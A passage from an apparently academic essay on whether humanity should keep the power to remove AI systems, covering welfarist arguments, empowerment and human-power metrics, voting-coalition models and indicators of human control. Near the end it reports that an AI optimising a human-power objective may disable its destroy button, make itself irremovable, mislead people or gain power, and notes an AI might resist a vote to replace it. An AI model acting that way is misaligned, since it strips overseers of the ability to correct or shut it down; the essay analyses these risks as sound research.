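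Staying put would not show that they consented, either. David Hume compared this argument to saying that a man who was carried onto a ship asleep accepts the captain's authority because he could jump into the sea.

However, later generations never choose the world they are born into. Nobody alive today agreed to farming or to the English language. If an earlier generation rejected the handover, later generations would not have chosen that either, and some of them might die of diseases that the AI systems would have cured. The objection specific to a permanent handover is that later generations couldn't change it if they wanted to.

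### If everyone's life goes better

*Welfarists* think that only well-being matters in itself, so they care who is in charge only to the extent that it makes lives better or worse. On this view, the one reason to regret losing control to excellent AI systems is the risk that lives would go worse.

Welfarists can explain most of what seems bad about domination by its effects on well-being. Masters have usually abused their power, slaves have lived in fear, and most people enjoy running their own lives. Perhaps the kindly master still seems troubling only because we can't really imagine one who is certain to stay kind. Real masters could change their minds, or die and leave their slaves to crueller heirs.

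The welfarist case is most persuasive when people must give up some welfare to keep their freedom. Suppose that an irremovable AI health service would prevent a million more deaths a year than a removable one, because it never has to wait for human approval or maintain backups. People who insist on being able to remove it, but would never do so, are accepting a million extra deaths a year to keep a power they won't use, which would be hard to justify to the families of those who die.

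Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, isn't a welfarist, but also thinks some domination might be acceptable. He points out that Sparrow's argument would also give us reason to hope God doesn't exist, since even a perfectly good God would have unchecked power over us, yet many people hope God does exist. He then imagines corrupt future humans who set out to destroy every alien civilisation that could threaten their luxury. A friendly AI that can't act against their wishes would let them do it, while one that can override them would stop them. Luck thinks the second future is clearly better, so we should want to be *optimally* free rather than as free as possible. He also notes that parents have power over their children that the children can't control, though he accepts that adults aren't children.

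The alien example shows that people should not always get their way when they want to harm others. It doesn't justify having an irremovable power run their hospitals and budgets, because a court can stop a crime without being able to override everyone about everything.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) asks whether control has value beyond insuring people's welfare, and leaves the question open. It compares the issue with Harry Frankfurt's example of a man who does something of his own accord, unaware that somebody was ready to make him do it if he hesitated. Frankfurt thought the man was still fully responsible. A welfarist might similarly say that an AI system that never interferes takes nothing away from anyone. *The Veto Variable* suggests that a defender of non-domination would ask whether the power stays unused because of the people subject to it. It does if they could stop the AI but are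 happy with it, but not if they avoid interference only because the AI prefers not to interfere.

This seems a good answer, because being responsible for what one did is different from being sure of what one will be free to do next. Frankfurt's man acted on his own decision, but he couldn't have done anything else.

The same paper raises a difficulty for people who want a permanent veto over AI, because a veto they can use at any time and for any reason is itself an unchecked power. If AI systems were beings whose freedom mattered, the principle used to protect people from AI would also make people's control of AI wrong. Welfarists would count the well-being of such systems along with everyone else's, whoever was in charge.

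The gap between the welfarist view and Pettit's depends on what well-being is. If well-being is pleasure, contented people lose nothing by living under an AI system they cannot remove. If it is getting what one wants, people who want to govern themselves are worse off when they don't, even if they never notice. But an AI system could make them stop wanting to, and then they would no longer be worse off.

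Even someone who cares only about pleasure should take the risk seriously. Suppose that life under the irremovable AI systems is worth 100 points a year, compared with 60 without them. After each year there is a chance $h$ that the systems turn bad, and then life is worth nothing for good. Over $n$ years, people can expect a total of

$$100 \times \frac{1-(1-h)^n}{h}$$

points. This beats 60 points a year for a century only if $h$ is below about 1.1%, and for a thousand years only if it is below about 0.11%. At 1% a year, the average over a thousand years would be just 10 points.

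If people could instead replace bad systems within five years, the same 1% risk would do them little harm. Even if keeping this ability reduced life to 95 points in good years, they would still average about 90 points over the long run. A welfarist should gladly give up those five points a year unless the risk were extremely small. Pettit would want to keep the ability even if there were no risk. People who can't fully check the AI systems would struggle to establish that the risk was that low.

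## Measuring human power

People deciding whether to keep the ability to replace their AI systems would want to know how much power they have now and whether it is shrinking. Governments publish regular figures for unemployment and inflation, but not for people's influence over events, and Moon and Boudreaux note that there is no widely accepted way to measure how far that influence has eroded. Researchers have proposed several mathematical measures, which give different results for the dependent civilisation.

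### Counting the outcomes people can choose

In 2005 Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a measure called *empowerment*, partly to help robots decide what to do when they have no specific task. *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) introduces the idea with the question of whether it is better to own a corkscrew than not. Most people would say yes, even if they had no bottle to open, because they like having options.

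The measure treats an agent's actions as messages that travel through the world to the agent's own senses. Empowerment is the largest amount of information that could get through:

$$\mathfrak{E} = \max_{p(a)} I(A; S)$$

Here $A$ is a sequence of actions and $S$ is what the agent observes afterwards. $I(A;S)$ measures, in bits, how much you learn about one from knowing the other. The maximum is taken over every probability distribution $p(a)$ over actions, so the result doesn't depend on what the agent actually does. The board of doctors that has never refused a drug still gets full credit for being able to refuse one, provided a refusal would work.

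If every action has one certain outcome, empowerment is $\log_2 n$, where $n$ is the number of distinguishable outcomes the agent can bring about. Suppose a region's engineers can build eight kinds of river crossing by themselves. With AI systems, the region can have any of 1,024 kinds. After 30 years, most of the engineers have retired, and without AI the region's only options would be a ferry or no crossing.

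| | Possible outcomes | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 8 | 3 bits |
| With AI | 1,024 | 10 bits |
| If the AI is later withdrawn | 2 | 1 bit |

The region's power has risen from 3 bits to 10, but the power it would keep without AI, its floor, has fallen from 3 bits to 1. Someone who tracked only current power would see a great success. The floor is harder to track because it depends on what would happen if the AI systems stopped.

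Empowerment falls if the AI systems are unreliable. If they follow a yes-or-no vote 90% of the time and do the opposite otherwise, the vote carries about 0.53 bits. If they ignore the vote and toss a coin, it carries none. But if they always do the opposite, it carries a full bit, because the outcome still depends entirely on the vote. Voters who knew this could get what they wanted by voting against it, while those who didn't know would always get the opposite of what they voted for.

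The measure also counts options that nobody cares about. An assembly that can't refuse a bridge but can paint it any of 1,024 colours has 10 bits of empowerment. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) gives a mathematical example in which a person has three steps to reach one of four goals. One robot blocks all four goals but lets her flip any of seven useless switches, or none, at each step, which gives her $8^3 = 512$ possible histories, or 9 bits. Another robot freezes the switches but lets her reach any one of the goals at any step, or none, which gives her $4 \times 3 + 1 = 13$ histories, or about 3.7 bits. A robot told to maximise her empowerment would therefore act like the first, blocking her goals and leaving her the switches.

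They chose that example to expose the flaw. They also simulated 50,000 random situations in which every outcome was something a person might want. Even then, ranking the situations by empowerment and by a score based on people's ability to reach their goals gave only moderately similar results, with an average rank correlation of 0.58.

Influence that people can't perceive doesn't count toward their empowerment. In an example from *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality* (2024), a robot can push a box but can't sense where the box is, so pushing it adds nothing to the robot's empowerment. Similarly, if anyone measured the voters' power after a year, the dependent civilisation's reading policy would add nothing to their power over how the children fare at 40, because the voters couldn't yet see the effect.

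### Counting goals people can reach

Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham avoid the useless switches by measuring how well people could reach goals. Their paper, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, proposes that AI systems should try to increase and protect human power, without having to know what any particular person wants. They score one person's power as

$$I_h = \log_2 \sum_{g} C_g^{\,\zeta}$$

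where $C_g$ is the chance that she would reach goal $g$ if she tried, reduced for any delay. The sum covers all the goals she might have. The exponent $\zeta$ is greater than 1, which rewards reliability, and Heitzig and Potham favour 2. With $\zeta = 2$, someone who is certain to reach whichever of four goals she chooses has 2 bits of power. Someone who can reach two of them for certain, and the others never, has 1 bit. Someone with a 50% chance at each of the four has none, although she can expect to succeed just as often as the second person.

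This measure allows for human error. Suppose a person choosing from a menu is 20 times as likely to pick the option she wants as any other single option. On a long menu, the many small chances of a mistake add up.

| Options on the menu | Chance of picking the one she wants | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 74% | 2.1 bits |
| 19 | 53% | 2.4 bits |
| 1,024 | 2% | −1.4 bits |

She does best with nineteen options. With 1,024, she is worse off than if she had no choice and one certain outcome, which scores zero. For similar reasons, an AI system with this objective would sometimes ask people to confirm an order. In one example, where the person makes mistakes 10% of the time, it asks once before acting.

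However, shortening a menu to 19 options is also agenda control. The measure treats all goals alike, so if the list of possible goals includes a ferry and 40 separate shades of green paint, leaving out the ferry lowers the score no more than leaving out one shade. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that a list of goals can distort the result, because some goals come in many more variations than others. The same problem affects the goal of dismissing the AI systems, which was largely what the argument about domination concerned. If people could reliably reach 1,025 goals and lost only that one, their score would fall by about 0.0014 bits.

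To add up power across a population, Heitzig and Potham use

$$P = -\log_2 \sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h}$$

where a larger $\xi$ gives more protection to the least powerful. With $\xi = 1$, two people with 3 bits each have a combined score of 2 bits. If one has 6 bits and the other has none, the score is slightly below zero, although the total number of bits is the same. Adding ten all-powerful rulers to a society would not change its score.

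The protection can be extremely strong. Suppose everyone has 1 bit, and one person loses hers so that $k$ others can gain. If $k \leq 2^{\xi} - 1$, no gain to the others makes up for her loss. This covers gains to as many as seven others when $\xi = 3$, and to everyone else on Earth when $\xi = 33$. Heitzig and Potham accept that this may seem extreme, but think the idea of minimal individual rights can justify it.

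Their full objective also penalises risk and drops in power over time. In its simplest form, for one person at one moment, it scores an uncertain situation by averaging $2^{-I_h}$ over the possibilities and taking minus the logarithm. If we treat the region as a single person with 10 bits, a 1% chance of losing the AI lowers the region's score to about 7.4 bits if its floor is 1 bit, but only to about 8.8 bits if its floor is 3. An AI system pursuing this objective would therefore have a reason to keep some engineers in practice, but only if it took the possibility of its own failure into account, which Heitzig and Potham suggest as an optional addition.

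Heitzig and Potham also describe some less welcome behaviour. In a simple model with one button that pauses the AI and another that destroys it, the AI usually leaves the pause button working but disables the destroy button, because losing the AI would permanently reduce the person's power. If people rely on it heavily or are likely to pause it often, it may disable both. So an AI system that tries to protect human power might make itself irremovable because people depend on it. It might also mislead people about one another if false beliefs helped them cooperate, or gain more power for itself than it gave them. Heitzig and Potham aren't sure that all of this behaviour is undesirable, since the AI would act this way only when doing so raised their measure of human power.

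So far the evidence consists of proofs and small models. A real system would need an accurate model of the world and of how people behave. Heitzig and Potham warn that a convenient but wrong model could lead to wishful thinking, and they call for independent attempts to break the approach and for experiments with real people.

If the dependent civilisation's AI systems reliably do what people ask, its citizens may score higher on this measure than anyone alive today. But the measure gives a voter little power over ferries even in a perfect democracy, because one voter among millions can almost never get a ferry built by herself. Empowerment has a similar problem, since a member of a five-person board can change the result only if the other four split evenly. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) notes that the single-agent version doesn't extend directly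 to several agents who affect one another. Heitzig and Potham mention the possibility of measuring the power of groups but don't develop it.

### Counting who can win a vote

Moon and Boudreaux start with groups, which they model using *social choice theory*, the mathematics of how groups make decisions. A coalition is *decisive* if its members get their way whenever they agree, whatever everyone else wants. It is *minimal* if it would stop being decisive as soon as any member left. They propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

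On a five-seat board that decides by majority, any three members can win a vote. There are ten ways to choose three members from five, so the board has ten minimal coalitions. The table shows what happens as AI systems replace human members.

| AI members | All-human coalitions | Mixed coalitions | All-AI coalitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |

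When the board has two AI members, the three humans can still win any vote if they all agree, but once it has three, the AI systems can win without any human and the humans need an AI system's vote to win. The number of all-human coalitions falls most when the first AI member joins, but the third has the biggest effect on who controls the board. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that policymakers consider a minimum level of human participation for high-stakes decisions, and the obvious minimum on this board is three humans.

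They call replacing members with AI systems *AI enfranchisement*. In *human disenfranchisement*, fewer people take part in decisions. If the board shrinks from five humans to three and then to one, the number of minimal coalitions falls from ten to three to one, and their size from three members to two to one. Every coalition is still entirely human, so tracking only whether members are human or AI would miss this change. AI enfranchisement leaves each minimal coalition on the five-seat board with three members, so tracking only size would miss it.

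Agenda control, which they also identify as a way that people lose agency, can leave all these counts unchanged. Suppose five humans vote on three bridges, and the AI system that wrote the list of options left out a ferry. The board still has ten minimal coalitions, all of them human. The AI system's power appears only if we count the minimal coalitions that could bring about a ferry. There are ten of these too, but each consists of three board members plus the AI system. Only somebody who knew the ferry was missing would think to count this way.

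Moon and Boudreaux's model has an end state in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. Boudreaux describes this to RAND as a world where AI systems are in control and would have to choose to give power back. But a human dictator would also meet the formal condition, because she is a coalition of one who decides everything. So would ten rulers who always got their way when they agreed, if no smaller group among them could do so. The condition therefore detects extreme concentration of power, but whether humanity has lost control also depends on who belongs to the coalition. The number of coalitions also doesn't determine whether the concentration is irreversible, since a dictator may die. Irreversibility depends on further facts, such as the two Boudreaux mentions, lost skills and the difficulty of removing AI systems from many institutions.

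In the dependent civilisation, only humans sit in the assembly and on the board of doctors, so a count of seats and votes would give the reassuring result that all decisive coalitions are human. The result would be the same whether or not the members had any real authority. Identifying who has real authority would take much more information, and in a power-grid emergency it would probably show that the AI system is decisive on its own.

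### What people could measure now

Kulveit and colleagues suggest more practical indicators, including the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, how much those systems spend without supervision, and how complex laws become. Boudreaux suggests watching how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many tasks an AI system has authority over. He cares most about how these change over time, since each act of delegation may be sensible on its own.

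| Indicator | Could anyone collect it now? | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| AI's share of corporate decisions | Partly. Firms could estimate it, but they have no agreed way to count decisions | A thousand routine orders could outweigh one choice of strategy, and a human signature could hide AI's role |
| AI spending without supervision | Yes, where payment records identify AI systems | A large sum may follow strict human instructions, while a small one may pay for something irreversible |
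| Complexity of laws | Yes, from published texts | Laws were hard to read before AI, and AI may help people understand them |
| How often people override AI | Yes, where software records recommendations and responses | A low rate may mean good advice or careless people |
| Time to decide | Yes, from the same records | People may leave a request open without reading it |
| Scope of AI authority | Yes, inside one organisation, from its records of permissions | Many narrow systems may all run on the same model |
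| Human seats on deciding bodies | Yes, from public records | The members may choose from a list that AI systems wrote |

The override rate is probably the easiest of these measures to misread. Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 recommendations, ten of them bad, and two boards each reject ten, so both have an override rate of 1%. One board rejects the ten bad recommendations, while the other picks ten at random and has about a one in ten chance of catching even one bad one.

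Regulators could make these figures less reliable by setting targets for them. A firm that had to show an override rate of at least 2% could tell its staff to reject every fiftieth recommendation. A firm that had to have a minimum number of human board members could appoint people who approve everything. RAND is developing "agency audits" to assess how each new AI model might affect human decision-making. These could include planted errors, which would be harder to game.

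Ruiz-Serra and colleagues propose a statistic that companies could calculate from records of how people use a service. It compares $p$, the share of people who get what they were trying to get, with $q$, the share who would have got it by chance:

$$d = p \log_2 \frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\log_2 \frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

Suppose patients are equally likely to want any of ten kinds of care, and two health services each give 90% of them the kind they want. The first service gives everyone the same package, which covers nine of the ten kinds. A patient's wishes make no difference to what she gets, so $p$ and $q$ are both 0.9 and $d$ is zero. The second gives each patient one kind of care and picks the right one nine times out of ten. Here $p$ is still 0.9 but $q$ is only 0.1, so $d$ is about 2.5 bits. A satisfaction survey could give the two services the same score, but $d$ differs because only the second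 service's care depends on what each patient wants.

The statistic has to be read alongside $p$, because a service that reliably gave people anything except what they wanted would also score above zero. Calculating it also requires accurate records of people's goals. Even then, a service could score well by satisfying wishes that AI systems had created. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues intend the statistic as a measurement and warn against training AI systems to maximise it.

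People could also test their influence by using it. Each year, the assembly could pick 100 small decisions at random, ask for something other than what the AI systems recommended, and record how often it got what it asked for. Some outcomes would be slightly worse, such as a town's streetlights, but the results would be better evidence of influence than a century of unanimous approvals. A rehearsal without AI could test the floor in a similar way. But an AI system that obeyed every small request might still resist a vote to replace it.
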